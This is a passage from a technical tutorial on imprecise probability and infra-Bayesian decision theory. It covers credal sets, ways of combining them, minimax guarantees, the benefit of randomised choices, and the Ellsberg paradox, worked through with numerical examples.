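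Kyburg and Pittarelli would rather keep the original set, even if it isn't convex, and doubt this would make computation much harder. For an agent that only compares upper expected losses, the choice is one of convenience. It can matter more when the agent combines the set with further information.

### Combining descriptions

Let $C_1$ and $C_2$ be credal sets with upper expectations $U_1$ and $U_2$. If the agent knows that at least one of the two descriptions holds but has no weights for them, it takes their union and closes it:

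$$C=\mathrm{cl}\,\mathrm{conv}(C_1\cup C_2),\qquad U(f)=\max\{U_1(f),\,U_2(f)\}.$$

Suppose components from one supplier have a failure rate between 0.1 and 0.3, and components from another have a rate between 0.5 and 0.6. An agent that has no idea which supplier was used gets the interval from 0.1 to 0.6. This interval includes rates such as 0.4, which neither supplier's components can have, but these are mixtures of rates they can have, so including them doesn't change the upper expectation.

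If the agent does have probabilities for the descriptions, it can use a weighted mixture. With weight $w$ on the first description,

$$C=\{wp_1+(1-w)p_2:\;p_1\in C_1,\;p_2\in C_2\},\qquad U(f)=wU_1(f)+(1-w)U_2(f).$$

The formula for $U$ holds because we can choose the worst $p_1$ and $p_2$ separately. If three quarters of the workshop's components come from the first supplier, the ultraprobability of failure is 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.375, and the lower probability is 0.2. The agent assigns an ordinary probability to each supplier and an interval to each supplier's quality. A Bayesian prior over exact hypotheses is the special case in which every credal set has one member.

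An intersection represents two constraints that both hold. Its upper expectation is

$$C=C_1\cap C_2,\qquad U(f)=\inf_g\,\bigl[U_1(g)+U_2(f-g)\bigr].$$

Here "inf" means the greatest lower bound over all ways of splitting $f$ into two parts, $g$ and $f-g$. For any split, the first constraint bounds one part and the second bounds the other, so the sum of these bounds is a bound on $f$. The best split gives the exact value if the two sets share a member.

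Using both constraints can give a tighter bound than using either one alone. Take the component that can run normally, run slowly or fail, with losses of 0, 0.5 and 1. If the agent knows only that failure has a probability of at most 0.5, its upper expected loss is 0.75. If it knows only that slow running has a probability of at most 0.2, its upper expected loss is 1. If it knows both, the worst case is failure with probability 0.5 and slow running with probability 0.2, so its upper expected loss is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6.

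*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* uses constraints of this kind in an example about traffic lights. Residents drive to the beach or the cinema. The expected total number of trips is fixed, but the split between the two destinations varies with the weather, the films and the lights themselves. Traffic on another road also has a fixed expected value. Given these two values, the credal set contains every distribution that satisfies both constraints, with no assumption about how drivers choose a destination.

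Adding the mixtures before applying a new constraint can weaken the agent's conclusions, and this is where Kyburg and Pittarelli's objection affects upper expectations too. Suppose the agent with the two independent tosses learns that the probability of two heads is exactly 0.13. The probability of heads is then the square root of 0.13, about 0.36, so the probability of heads followed by tails is about 0.23. If the agent had already added the mixtures, it could conclude only that this probability is between 0.17 and 0.23. An agent that expects to learn more constraints should therefore keep its original list of candidates and add the mixtures last.

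### Uncertainty that comes in stages

The semidirect product describes a later outcome that depends on an earlier one. Let $C$ be a credal set for the earlier outcome $x$, and for each $x$ let $K(x)$ be a credal set for the later outcome $y$. The product $C\ltimes K$ contains every joint distribution $p(x)\,k(y\mid x)$ with $p$ in $C$ and $k(\cdot\mid x)$ in $K(x)$. Its upper expectation is

$$U_{C\ltimes K}(f)=U_C\bigl(x\mapsto U_{K(x)}(y\mapsto f(x,y))\bigr).$$

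To calculate it, we first find the upper expectation of $f$ over the later outcome for each $x$, then take the upper expectation of these results over $x$.

Suppose the component's failure rate today is between 0.2 and 0.6. If it survives, tomorrow's rate is again in that interval. If it fails, the workshop replaces it with a better one whose rate is between 0.1 and 0.3. The upper expected number of failures over both days is 0.6 if the component survives today and 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 if it fails. The worst rate for today is therefore 0.6, and the upper expected number overall is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 1.3 = 1.02.

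A medical example in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* has the same structure. A doctor chooses a treatment each month for a patient who may have symptoms A, B and C. Studies give the probability of A under each treatment, and the probability of C given the treatment and whether A and B are present, apart from some unknown numbers that vary between patients. Nobody can predict B. Once those numbers are fixed, one can build the credal set from a single distribution for A, then all distributions for B, then a single distribution for C that depends on A and B.

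The semidirect product lets the unknown part differ after each earlier outcome, which may be more freedom than the agent's knowledge justifies. If the component's failure rate is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6 and is the same on both days, the probability that it fails today and works tomorrow is at most 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the rate can change overnight to any other value in that range, the maximum is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

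In *Compositional imprecise probability*, Liell-Cock and Staton (2024) study this difference using small programs that combine a fair coin with a Knightian choice, a true-or-false value whose probability is completely unknown. If the coin lands heads, the program returns red when the value is true and green when it is false. If it lands tails, the program returns red when the value is true and blue when it is false. The programs differ in whether heads and tails share one Knightian choice or each have their own.

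Suppose green has a loss of 0, red a loss of 0.5 and blue a loss of 1. With a shared choice, the program either always returns red, returns green and blue with equal probability, or follows a mixture of the two. The expected loss is 0.5 in every case. With separate choices, the program can also return red and blue with equal probability, which raises the upper expected loss to 0.75. A semidirect product gives separate choices if it starts with the coin, and a shared choice if it starts with the Knightian choice.

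Many programming languages treat two such steps as interchangeable when neither uses the other's result. Liell-Cock and Staton show that if this rule holds along with the usual rules for if-then-else, the two programs must be equivalent, although their credal sets differ. They solve this by giving each Knightian choice a name, so that two steps with the same name share a choice. They prove that the resulting credal sets are never larger than those from composing the convex sets directly, and are sometimes smaller.

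### Guessing four bits

Suppose an agent has to guess four bits, and its loss is the number of errors. (Dividing the loss by 4 would put it on the usual scale from 0 to 1.) Bits 1 and 3 come from a fair coin, whatever happened before. Bits 2 and 4 may each follow any rule, including one that depends on earlier bits.

The agent can build its credal set as a semidirect product in four stages, alternating between the fair coin and the set of all distributions on one bit. It can also start from a list of candidates. 64 candidates with fixed rules are enough, because bit 2 can depend on bit 1 in 4 ways and bit 4 can depend on the two coin bits in 16 ways. Closing the set then adds all the random rules.

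Let the agent guess 0 every time. Starting from the end, bit 4 adds at most one expected error, bit 3 adds a half, bit 2 adds at most one, and bit 1 adds a half:

$$\overline E[\text{errors}]=\tfrac12+1+\tfrac12+1=3.$$

The worst candidate sets both unconstrained bits to 1. Any other fixed sequence of guesses has the same upper expectation, because some candidate sets bits 2 and 4 to the opposite of those guesses. Under a uniform prior over the 16 possible sequences, each guess is wrong with probability 1/2, so the expected number of errors is 2. The difference is proportionally larger for the event that all four guesses are wrong, which has ultraprobability 1/4 but probability 1/16 under the uniform prior.

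The agent can do better by guessing at random. If it flips its own coin for each guess, and the bits don't depend on the guesses, each guess is wrong with probability 1/2 under every member of the set, so the upper expected number of errors falls to 2. A Bayesian never needs to randomise, because some fixed decision is always at least as good. But with a credal set, as *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* points out, a random decision can have a strictly better worst case than every fixed one. The benefit disappears if a candidate can make each bit depend on the guess. Candidates that predict the agent's policy raise further questions.

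The uniform prior gives the same figure of 2 for every sequence of guesses, but it does so because it assumes that the unconstrained bits are fair. Kosoy discussed this assumption for an endless sequence of bits in a later AXRP interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, and pointed out that a wrong assumption about the unpredictable bits can stop the agent from learning the predictable ones.

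For example, suppose every even bit is 0 and every odd bit is 1. One hypothesis correctly gives each even bit a probability of 1 of being 0, but gives each odd bit a probability of only 0.5 of being 1. Another gives each even bit a probability of 0.6 of being 0 and each odd bit a probability of 0.9 of being 1. The first hypothesis gives each pair of bits a probability of 0.5, and the second gives it 0.54. After 100 pairs, the odds have moved by a factor of about 2,200 in favour of the second hypothesis, even though it is wrong about the even bits.

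### When the total mass is below 1

The homogeneous ultradistributions described earlier consist of contributions, whose total mass can be below 1. Write $\theta(x)$ for the mass that a contribution $\theta$ gives to an outcome $x$. A homogeneous ultracontribution is a more general belief of the same kind. It is a non-empty, closed, convex set $\Theta$ of contributions that also contains everything below its members: if $\theta$ is in $\Theta$ and $0\le\theta'(x)\le\theta(x)$ for every outcome $x$, then $\theta'$ is in $\Theta$. The upper expectation of a loss $L$ is

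$$U_\Theta(L)=\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\sum_x\theta(x)L(x).$$

The members of a homogeneous ultracontribution can all have total mass less than 1. If a contribution has a total mass of 0.8, the missing 0.2 counts as zero loss, as if the agent's problem had ended with probability 0.2 before any loss occurred. Mass goes missing, for example, when an agent discards the histories that its observations have ruled out.

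Adding smaller contributions never raises the upper expected loss, because losses are never negative. The agent could leave them out without changing any bound, but including them gives each belief a single standard form. Two different homogeneous ultracontributions always give different upper expectations for some nonnegative loss.

To see why, suppose a contribution $\eta$ lies outside $\Theta$. By the separation argument used for credal sets, some quantity $k$ has a higher expected value under $\eta$ than under any member of $\Theta$. Let $k^+$ be $k$ with its negative values replaced by 0. This replacement can't lower the expected value under $\eta$. It also doesn't raise the maximum over $\Theta$, because for each member, $\Theta$ also contains a version with no mass on the outcomes where $k$ is negative, and $k$ has the same expected value under that version as $k^+$ has under the original.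 So $k^+$ is a nonnegative quantity that separates $\eta$ from $\Theta$.

The union, weighted mixture and semidirect product have the same formulas as before when the losses are nonnegative. Intersections behave differently because two homogeneous ultracontributions always share the contribution with zero mass. Suppose the component's failure rate is between 0.2 and 0.6 according to one source, and between 0.7 and 0.9 according to another. No probability distribution satisfies both. But if each set also includes every contribution smaller than one of its members, the intersection consists of all contributions with a mass of at most 0.6 on failure and at most 0.3 on survival. Their total mass is at most 0.9, and the missing 0.1 is due to the contradiction between the sources.

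Even when two credal sets share a distribution, adding the smaller contributions before intersecting can give a looser bound. Suppose the component can crack, leak or keep working. One source reports that cracks and leaks are equally probable, and another reports that cracks are 1.5 times as probable as leaks. Both reports can be right only if cracks and leaks have probability 0, so the intersection of the credal sets gives a breakdown an ultraprobability of 0. But a contribution with mass 0.5 on cracks and 0.4 on leaks lies below both (0.5, 0.5) from the first source and (0.6, 0.4) from the second. The intersection of the enlarged sets therefore includes it and gives a breakdown an ultraprobability of 0.9.

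Missing mass also breaks one of the four basic properties of the upper expectation. A constant loss $c$ has an upper expectation of $c$ times the largest total mass in the set, which may be less than $c$. As a result, adding the same constant to the loss of every act can change which act the agent prefers. Suppose act D has a loss of 0.625 in every outcome, but its largest total mass is 0.8, so its upper expected loss is 0.5. Act F has a loss of 0.45 and a mass of 1, so the agent prefers F. Adding 0.3 to the loss of both acts raises the upper expected loss to 0.74 for D and 0.75 for F, so the agent now prefers D.

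Losses and rewards stop being simple mirror images for the same reason. If one replaces a loss $L$ by the reward $1-L$, a contribution $\theta$ of total mass $m$ gives an expected reward of

$$\sum_x\theta(x)\,(1-L(x))=m-\sum_x\theta(x)L(x).$$

This treats the missing mass $1-m$ as a reward of 0, the worst result, whereas the loss version treated it as a loss of 0, the best result. The smallest expected reward over a homogeneous ultracontribution would then always be 0, because the set contains the contribution with no mass. The offset described earlier, $1-m$ for each contribution, corrects this.

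Suppose a set consists of two contributions, their mixtures and everything below them. The first has a mass of 0.9 and a loss of 0.3 in every outcome where it has mass. The second has a mass of 0.2 and a loss of 1.

| | First contribution | Second contribution | Worst case over the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Expected reward, missing mass worth 0 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
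| Expected reward, missing mass worth 1 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Only the last row agrees with the first, since 0.73 = 1 − 0.27. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* calls a reward belief with these offsets a cohomogeneous inframeasure. The row where missing mass is worth 0 represents a different belief, in which the candidates with the least mass tend to determine the bound. With losses, a candidate with little mass can contribute only a small expected loss, so it rarely determines the bound.

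## The guarantee and how it is proved

An agent that builds its credal sets from candidate environments gets an upper expected loss for each policy. We call this the policy's guaranteed loss, because the policy's true expected loss can't exceed it if the true environment is one of the candidates.

### The proof

Let $\mu^*$ be the true environment, $\pi$ a policy, and $C_\pi$ the credal set that the candidates produce under $\pi$. The guarantee is

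$$\mu^{*\pi}\in C_\pi\;\Longrightarrow\;E_{\mu^{*\pi}}[L]\;\le\;\overline E_{C_\pi}[L].$$

The left side is the expected loss under $\mu^{*\pi}$, and the right side is the largest expected loss under any member of $C_\pi$. If $\mu^*$ is on the list of candidates, then $\mu^{*\pi}$ is in $C_\pi$ by construction, so the inequality holds.

The proof only requires the true distribution over histories to be in the set, so the true environment doesn't have to be one of the listed candidates. It can be a mixture of them, or differ from all of them after histories that $\pi$ never produces. For example, an agent that always chooses A can be wrong about what the backup does without affecting its bound.

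The agent doesn't need to be able to compute the true environment either. Suppose its set contains every environment in which the component's failure probability, given the history so far, is between 0.2 and 0.6 each day. The actual rate might depend on the weather and on wear in a way no one could calculate. The policy "always A" still has an expected loss of at most 0.6. Kosoy stressed in her interview with Filan that the guarantee holds if the environment is somewhere inside the convex set.

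### The policy with the smallest guaranteed loss

A minimax policy is one whose guaranteed loss is as small as possible:

$$\pi^*\in\arg\min_{\pi}\,\overline E_{C_\pi}[L].$$

If there are finitely many actions and observations and the loss is continuous, such a policy exists, even over infinitely many days. There may be more than one.

No policy has a better bound over the same candidates. Suppose policy $\pi$ has an expected loss of at most $b$ under every candidate. Some candidate gives $\pi$ an expected loss equal to its guaranteed loss, or arbitrarily close to it if the list is infinite. So $b$ is at least the guaranteed loss of $\pi$, which is at least that of $\pi^*$. To get a smaller bound, the agent would have to rule out some candidates.

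We can now solve the one-day component problem, where $q$ is between 0.2 and 0.6. The table includes A′, which reverses A's losses.

| | Expected loss | Guaranteed loss | Average under the uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | $q$ | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Act A′ | $1-q$ | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Act B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The minimax agent chooses B, and the Bayesian agent with the uniform prior chose A. A is better than B whenever $q$ is below 0.5, which is three quarters of the interval. At $q=0.2$, A is better by 0.3, while B is never better by more than 0.1. Whether an agent ought to give up A's advantage for a smaller guaranteed loss is a separate question from whether the guarantee is true.

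The rules sometimes agree. Aryal and colleagues tested a choice between two slot-machine arms. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities can change every round for unknown reasons. Their infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would pick the same arm. The Bayesian agents that did worse in the experiment had priors concentrated on a single corner of the allowed region, and Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian could use other priors.

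When a policy runs over many days, its worst candidate can be one that does less damage on some days than another candidate would. Infra-Bayesians personify the choice of the worst candidate as "Murphy". *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a 2023 post, points out that Murphy knows the agent's whole policy and can be generous early to do more harm later.

For example, suppose the workshop runs for 12 days with equal weights, and the failure rate can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 each day. The agent starts with A. If the component works on day 1, the agent stays with A, and otherwise it switches to B for good. If the component fails on day 1, the total loss is 1 + 11 × 0.5 = 6.5. If it works, the expected total loss is at most 11 × 0.6 = 6.6. The worst candidate therefore has a failure rate of 0.2 on day 1 and, if the component works that day, 0.6 on every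 later day.

### Why flipping a coin can help

Suppose B isn't available. The best fixed act is then A, with a guaranteed loss of 0.6. But the agent can flip a fair coin and choose A on heads and A′ on tails. Its expected loss is

$$\tfrac12 q+\tfrac12(1-q)=0.5,$$

whatever $q$ is. The coin flip guarantees 0.5, although neither of the acts it chooses between does.

The coin flip has a lower guaranteed loss than 0.7, the average of the two acts' guaranteed losses, because A is worst at $q=0.6$, A′ is worst at $q=0.2$, and $q$ can't have both values. Subadditivity has the same effect when an agent splits its stake between the two acts, but a coin flip also works for acts that can't be split.

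The coin has to be fair in this example. If the agent chooses A with probability $s$, its guaranteed loss is $0.4+0.2s$ when $s$ is at least a half and $0.8-0.6s$ when it is less. The guaranteed loss is therefore 0.52 if the agent chooses A 60% of the time and 0.56 if it chooses A 40% of the time.

Mixing doesn't help if the same distribution is worst for both acts. In the two-armed experiment, the worst case for both arms is when the first gives a reward with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.4. Mixing them only guarantees an average of their two guaranteed rewards, so the agent should always choose the second arm.

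### The minimax theorem

How much can randomising achieve? John von Neumann answered this for two-player games in 1928. Let $x$ be a probability distribution over the agent's acts, and let $L_x$ be the average of their losses with weights $x(a)$. If there are finitely many acts and outcomes, and $C$ is a credal set, then

$$\min_x\max_{p\in C}E_p[L_x]\;=\;\max_{p\in C}\min_x E_p[L_x].$$

On the left, the agent commits to a way of randomising and then faces the worst distribution for it. On the right, the agent knows the distribution $p$ before it chooses, but $p$ is the hardest one to do well against. By the theorem, these two numbers are equal, and game theorists call this number the value of the game.

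*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* explains that the decision problem has the same structure as a game between two players with opposite interests, but no actual opponent. The second player represents the agent's aversion to risk about the part of the world for which it has no probabilities.

One half of the theorem, that the left side is never smaller than the right, is easy to prove. For any $x$ and any $p$ in $C$, the worst case for $x$ is at least $E_p[L_x]$, which is at least the smallest expected loss that any choice achieves against $p$. This gives a quick way to check that a policy is minimax. In the component problem, A, A′ and B all have an expected loss of 0.5 at $q=0.5$, so no way of choosing among them can guarantee less than 0.5. Both B and the fair coin flip guarantee exactly 0.5, so both are minimax.

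The other half uses the separation of convex sets:

1. Let $v$ be the right side of the equation. For each $p$ in $C$, make a list of the numbers $E_p[L_a]-v$, one for each act $a$. Treat this list as a point with one coordinate per act.
2. These points form a convex set $K$, because $C$ is convex and expected losses are linear in $p$. For every $p$, some act has an expected loss of at most $v$, so no point of $K$ has all its coordinates positive.
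3. A hyperplane therefore separates $K$ from the points whose coordinates are all positive. This gives weights $w$, not all zero, with $w\cdot k\le 0$ for every $k$ in $K$. None of the weights is negative, because the positive points extend without limit in every coordinate direction.
4. Divide the weights by their total to get a probability distribution $x$ over acts. Then $E_p[L_x]\le v$ for every $p$ in $C$, so randomising with $x$ guarantees at most $v$.

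Step 2 depends on the mixtures. Suppose the component comes from one of two batches, with failure rates of 0.2 and 0.6, and the only acts are A and A′. An agent that knew the batch would choose A for the first, with a loss of 0.2, and A′ for the second, with a loss of 0.4. Its worst loss would be 0.4, but an agent that doesn't know the batch can't guarantee a loss below 0.5. The equality holds only if the right side also includes mixtures of the two batches, particularly the one with a failure rate of 0.5. Adding the mixtures doesn't change any policy's guaranteed loss, but it lets us find the single distribution that shows why no policy can guarantee a lower loss.

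The theorem also covers problems that last several days. The "acts" are then whole policies, one of which the agent picks at random at the start, and mixtures of candidate environments replace the distributions. More general versions allow infinitely many choices if the sets are compact and convex and the loss is continuous. Without such conditions, equality can fail. Suppose the agent and the environment each pick a whole number, and the agent has a loss of 1 if the environment's number is at least as large as its own. If the agent knows the distribution of the environment's number, it can make its expected loss arbitrarily small by picking a large enough number. If it has to commit first, even to a random choice, the environment can bring the agent's expected loss arbitrarily close to 1 in the same way.

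### A randomised choice that beats the cautious one

*Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares several decision rules using a coin that lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.7. The agent chooses one of six gambles, three of which appear below. The numbers are gains, so higher is better.

| | Heads | Tails | Lowest expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
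| Gamble 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Gamble 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 |
| Gamble 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| Gamble 3 with probability 0.8, otherwise gamble 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

If the agent has to choose just one of the six gambles, the rule that maximises the lowest expected gain picks gamble 5. But the mixture in the last row, which isn't among Troffaes's options, guarantees an expected gain of 2.4. No other mixture guarantees more, because if heads has probability 0.4, none of the six gambles has an expected gain above 2.4.

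Gamble 5 isn't the best of the six under any probability of heads, but the mixture ties for best when that probability is 0.4. In general, if the agent can randomise, every minimax choice is among the best under some distribution. Let $p^*$ be a distribution that attains the maximum on the right side of the theorem. Under $p^*$, every choice has an expected loss of at least $v$, and a minimax choice has an expected loss of at most $v$, so a minimax choice is among the best for an agent that believes $p^*$.

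The converse is false, because having the least favourable belief is not enough to get the best guarantee. A Bayesian agent that gave the component a failure probability of 0.5 would be indifferent between A, A′ and B, so it might choose A, which guarantees only 0.6.

### What happens if the environment can see the coin

This assumes that the environment can't depend on how the coin lands. It can depend on the agent's 1/2 probability of choosing A, since the left side of the theorem already allows for the worst distribution given $x$. But if the failure rate can depend on the result of the flip, the worst candidate has a rate of 0.6 when the agent chooses A and 0.2 when it chooses A′. The expected loss is then 0.7, the average of the two acts' guaranteed losses, and flipping the coin is worse than choosing A.

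If the environment learns the coin's result with probability $\ell$, the flip's guaranteed loss is $0.5+0.2\ell$. B, which needs no coin, is then strictly better for any positive $\ell$.

*“Dice”-sion–Making Under Uncertainty*, a study of when random decisions beat fixed ones, makes the assumption explicit by giving the agent a random device that is independent of every uncertain factor in the problem. Diffractor and Vanessa find this too strong for an agent that is part of its environment. They allow only deterministic policies and put the random number generator in the environment. The agent decides to use the generator, observes the result, and acts on it.

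The generator can then have faults like any other part of the world. Diffractor and Vanessa mention a generator that a strong magnetic field biases towards 0, and a nanobot too small to carry a secure generator. If the agent's set includes candidates with a biased or leaking generator, the guaranteed loss already accounts for these faults. An agent that knows its generator is sound can leave those candidates out and get the full benefit of randomising.

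### What an average guarantees

An agent could instead average over the candidates. Let $w(h)$ be the prior weight of candidate $h$, $\ell_h(\pi)$ the expected loss of policy $\pi$ under $h$, and $m(\pi)=\sum_h w(h)\,\ell_h(\pi)$ the Bayesian average. Losses are never negative, so the average is at least as large as any one of its terms. Hence

$$\ell_h(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{m(\pi)}{w(h)}.$$

A Bayesian average therefore bounds the loss under each candidate that has positive weight. For act A, with failure rates of 0.2 and 0.6 weighted equally, the average loss is 0.4 and the bound is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which is above both true losses. This is the tightest bound possible given only the average and the weight, because the other candidates might all have a loss of 0.

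The bound for a candidate is useless if the average loss is at least as large as the candidate's weight, since a loss can't exceed 1 anyway. Suppose 98% of components come from a good batch with a failure rate of 0.01 and the rest from a faulty batch with a rate of 0.95. Act A has an average loss of about 0.029, so a Bayesian chooses it over B. Its expected loss with a faulty component is 0.95, but the Bayesian bound for that batch is 0.029/0.02, or about 1.4. With a thousand equally weighted candidates, the average loss would have to be below 0.001 for the bound to be useful for any of them. Under a uniform prior over an interval, each exact rate has weight 0, so the formula gives no bound for any single rate.

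A Bayesian could also calculate the loss under each candidate and find the largest, which would give the same guaranteed loss for A as before. But the Bayesian doesn't choose its policy to make this number small. If the 98% is a well-supported frequency, the agent should include it in its credal set. The guarantee is most useful when the agent would have to make up the weights.

When Filan asked what one would lose by averaging over the convex set, Kosoy replied that any average leads back to the Bayesian setting, where guarantees generally require the true environment to be absolutely continuous with respect to the prior. This means that the environment gives probability 0 to every event to which the prior gives probability 0. She added that it is unclear how to average over an infinite-dimensional set.

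Aryal and colleagues tested how much a bad prior can reduce an agent's reward. One of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In "risky" worlds, the 0.7 arm can also give a reward of −1000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm is which, but not to whether the world is risky. They measured regret, which is how much less reward the agent got than a policy chosen with knowledge of the world.

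| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent matched the Bayesian with the correct prior, without needing information about how common such worlds were. In mostly safe worlds, it had about a hundred times the Bayesian's median regret, because it kept avoiding the arm that would have been dangerous in a risky world. These are small artificial problems with a built-in trap, so they illustrate the trade-off but don't show how often it would arise in practice.

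### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee is about expected loss, and a single run can be worse. B and the coin flip both guarantee an expected loss of 0.5, but B's loss is always 0.5, whereas the coin flip has a loss of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. An agent that mainly wants to avoid a loss of 1 should look at the ultraprobability of that event, which is 0 for B, 0.5 for the coin flip, and 0.6 for A.

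The average loss over many days can be more predictable than the loss on a single day. If the failure probability never exceeds 0.6, whatever happened on earlier days, then over 1,000 equally weighted days "always A" has less than a 1% chance of an average loss above 0.65. This follows from the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a standard bound on sums of random quantities. The bound no longer holds if the set also contains an environment in which the component has a 0.6 probability of being a dud that fails every day. The expected loss there is also 0.6, but in 60% of runs the average loss is 1, however long the run.

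If the true environment is outside the set, the guarantee doesn't apply. For example, if $q$ is really 0.7, A's expected loss is 0.7, above the limit of 0.6. The agent can recover a weaker bound if it knows how far outside the set the truth might be. Suppose the true distribution over histories differs from that of some member of the set by at most $\delta$ in the probability of any event. The expected loss then exceeds the guaranteed limit by at most $\delta$, because losses are between 0 and 1. But small errors about each day can add up to a large $\delta$ over a long history.

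The obvious precaution is to use a larger set, but this weakens the bound. Here are the guaranteed losses for wider intervals:

| Range of $q$ | Act A | Act A′ | Act B | Fair coin flip between A and A′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the agent knows nothing about $q$. A's expected loss is guaranteed not to exceed 1, but this is true of every act by definition. B still has a bound of 0.5, but the agent could have read this off the table of losses without any belief about the component. Troffaes notes that under complete ignorance, the rule always reduces to comparing each act's worst outcome.

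The rule can then fail to favor obvious improvements. Suppose a new backup has a loss of 0.5 on days when the component fails but only 0.1 on days when it works. It is never worse than B and sometimes much better, but if $q$ can be anything from 0 to 1, both have a guaranteed loss of 0.5. Troffaes avoids this by first discarding every option that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. The agent doesn't need this step with the original interval, because the new backup then has a guaranteed loss of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34.

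## Why judge by the worst candidate

In the workshop, a minimax agent gives up act A's advantage at low failure rates in return for a smaller guaranteed loss. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. The evidence supports no single prior over the candidates.
2. The agent wants a bound on its expected loss that holds under every candidate.
3. Only the worst candidate supplies such a bound.

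The conclusion is that the agent should compare policies by their upper expected loss.

### The missing prior

The workshop agent's evidence fits many priors, and A is better under some of them and B under others. In Troffaes's example of a coin with an uncertain bias, one gamble is best if the probability of heads is below 0.4, another if it is between 0.4 and 2/3, and a third if it is higher. If an agent picks this probability arbitrarily, its choice of gamble is arbitrary too.

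A Bayesian can accept all this and still keep the prior. Frank Ramsey and later Leonard Savage inferred a person's probabilities from the bets the person is willing to make. Savage proved that if a person's choices obey certain postulates, we can infer from them which events the person considers more probable, and that with further postulates we can infer exact probabilities. On this view an agent doesn't need evidence for a prior, because it has one as long as its choices obey the postulates. The lack of evidence matters only if a reasonable agent can violate them.

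### Ellsberg's two urns

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which many reasonable people break Savage's axioms. He asks the reader to imagine two urns, each with 100 balls that are red or black. Urn I has an unknown number of red balls, from 0 to 100. Urn II has exactly 50 of each colour. The reader bets on a colour, draws one ball, and wins $100 if the colour is right.

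Most people don't care which colour they bet on within either urn. But they would rather bet on Urn II than Urn I, whether the bet is on red or black. A small minority prefers Urn I for both colours. Ellsberg collected these answers informally, though he cites a nearly identical experiment by J. S. Chipman that supports them.

No probabilities fit the majority's choices. If people prefer the bet that they consider more likely to win, then

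$$P(\text{red}_{II})>P(\text{red}_{I})\quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{black}_{II})>P(\text{black}_{I}).$$

Each urn's two probabilities sum to 1, so adding the inequalities gives 1 > 1, which is impossible. Ultraprobabilities do fit the choices. If a person knows nothing about Urn I, losing a bet on it has an ultraprobability of 1 whichever colour they choose, compared with 0.5 for a bet on Urn II.

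The preference may depend on the person being unable to choose the colour. Ellsberg notes that people who could choose might flip a coin to decide which colour to bet on. They would then win with probability 0.5 from either urn, whatever Urn I contains.

The conflict is mainly with the sure-thing principle, which requires that if two acts have the same payoff in some event, the size of that payoff must not affect the choice between them. A version with a single urn shows this more clearly. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) describes an urn with 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in an unknown ratio. The last column of the table gives each bet's lowest expected payoff.

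| | Black | Red | Yellow | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Bet 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.33 |
| Bet 4 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |

Bets 3 and 4 are bets 1 and 2 with an extra 10 on yellow, so by the sure-thing principle anyone who prefers bet 1 to bet 2 must prefer bet 3 to bet 4. The typical Ellsberg choices are bets 1 and 4, and an agent that judges by the worst case makes the same choices. The extra 10 helps bet 4 more than bet 3 because red and yellow always total 80 balls.

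Ellsberg called this behaviour deliberate and orderly, but he reported that his colleague Howard Raiffa thought people needed more drill in Savage's axioms. Ellsberg held that none of the familiar decision rules matched the pattern and described it with another simple rule, but he didn't claim that people judge by the worst case. His examples make it plausible that a reasonable agent can lack a prior, but they don't establish what should replace it.

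### Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, found axioms under which an agent must judge by the worst case. The journal version appeared in 1989. In their setting, an act assigns a lottery with known probabilities to each state of the world. An agent mixes two acts by mixing their lotteries in every state. Gilboa and Schmeidler use six axioms:

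- **Weak order.** The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
- **Certainty-independence.** The agent prefers $f$ to $g$ exactly when it prefers a mixture of $f$ and $h$ to the same mixture of $g$ and $h$, for every constant act $h$, meaning one with the same lottery in every state.
- **Continuity.** If $f$ is better than $g$ and $g$ is better than $h$, then some mixture of $f$ and $h$ is better than $g$ and another is worse.
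- **Monotonicity.** If $f$ is at least as good as $g$ in every state, then $f$ is at least as good as $g$.
- **Uncertainty aversion.** If the agent is indifferent between $f$ and $g$, it considers any mixture of them at least as good as either.
- **Non-degeneracy.** The agent isn't indifferent between all acts.

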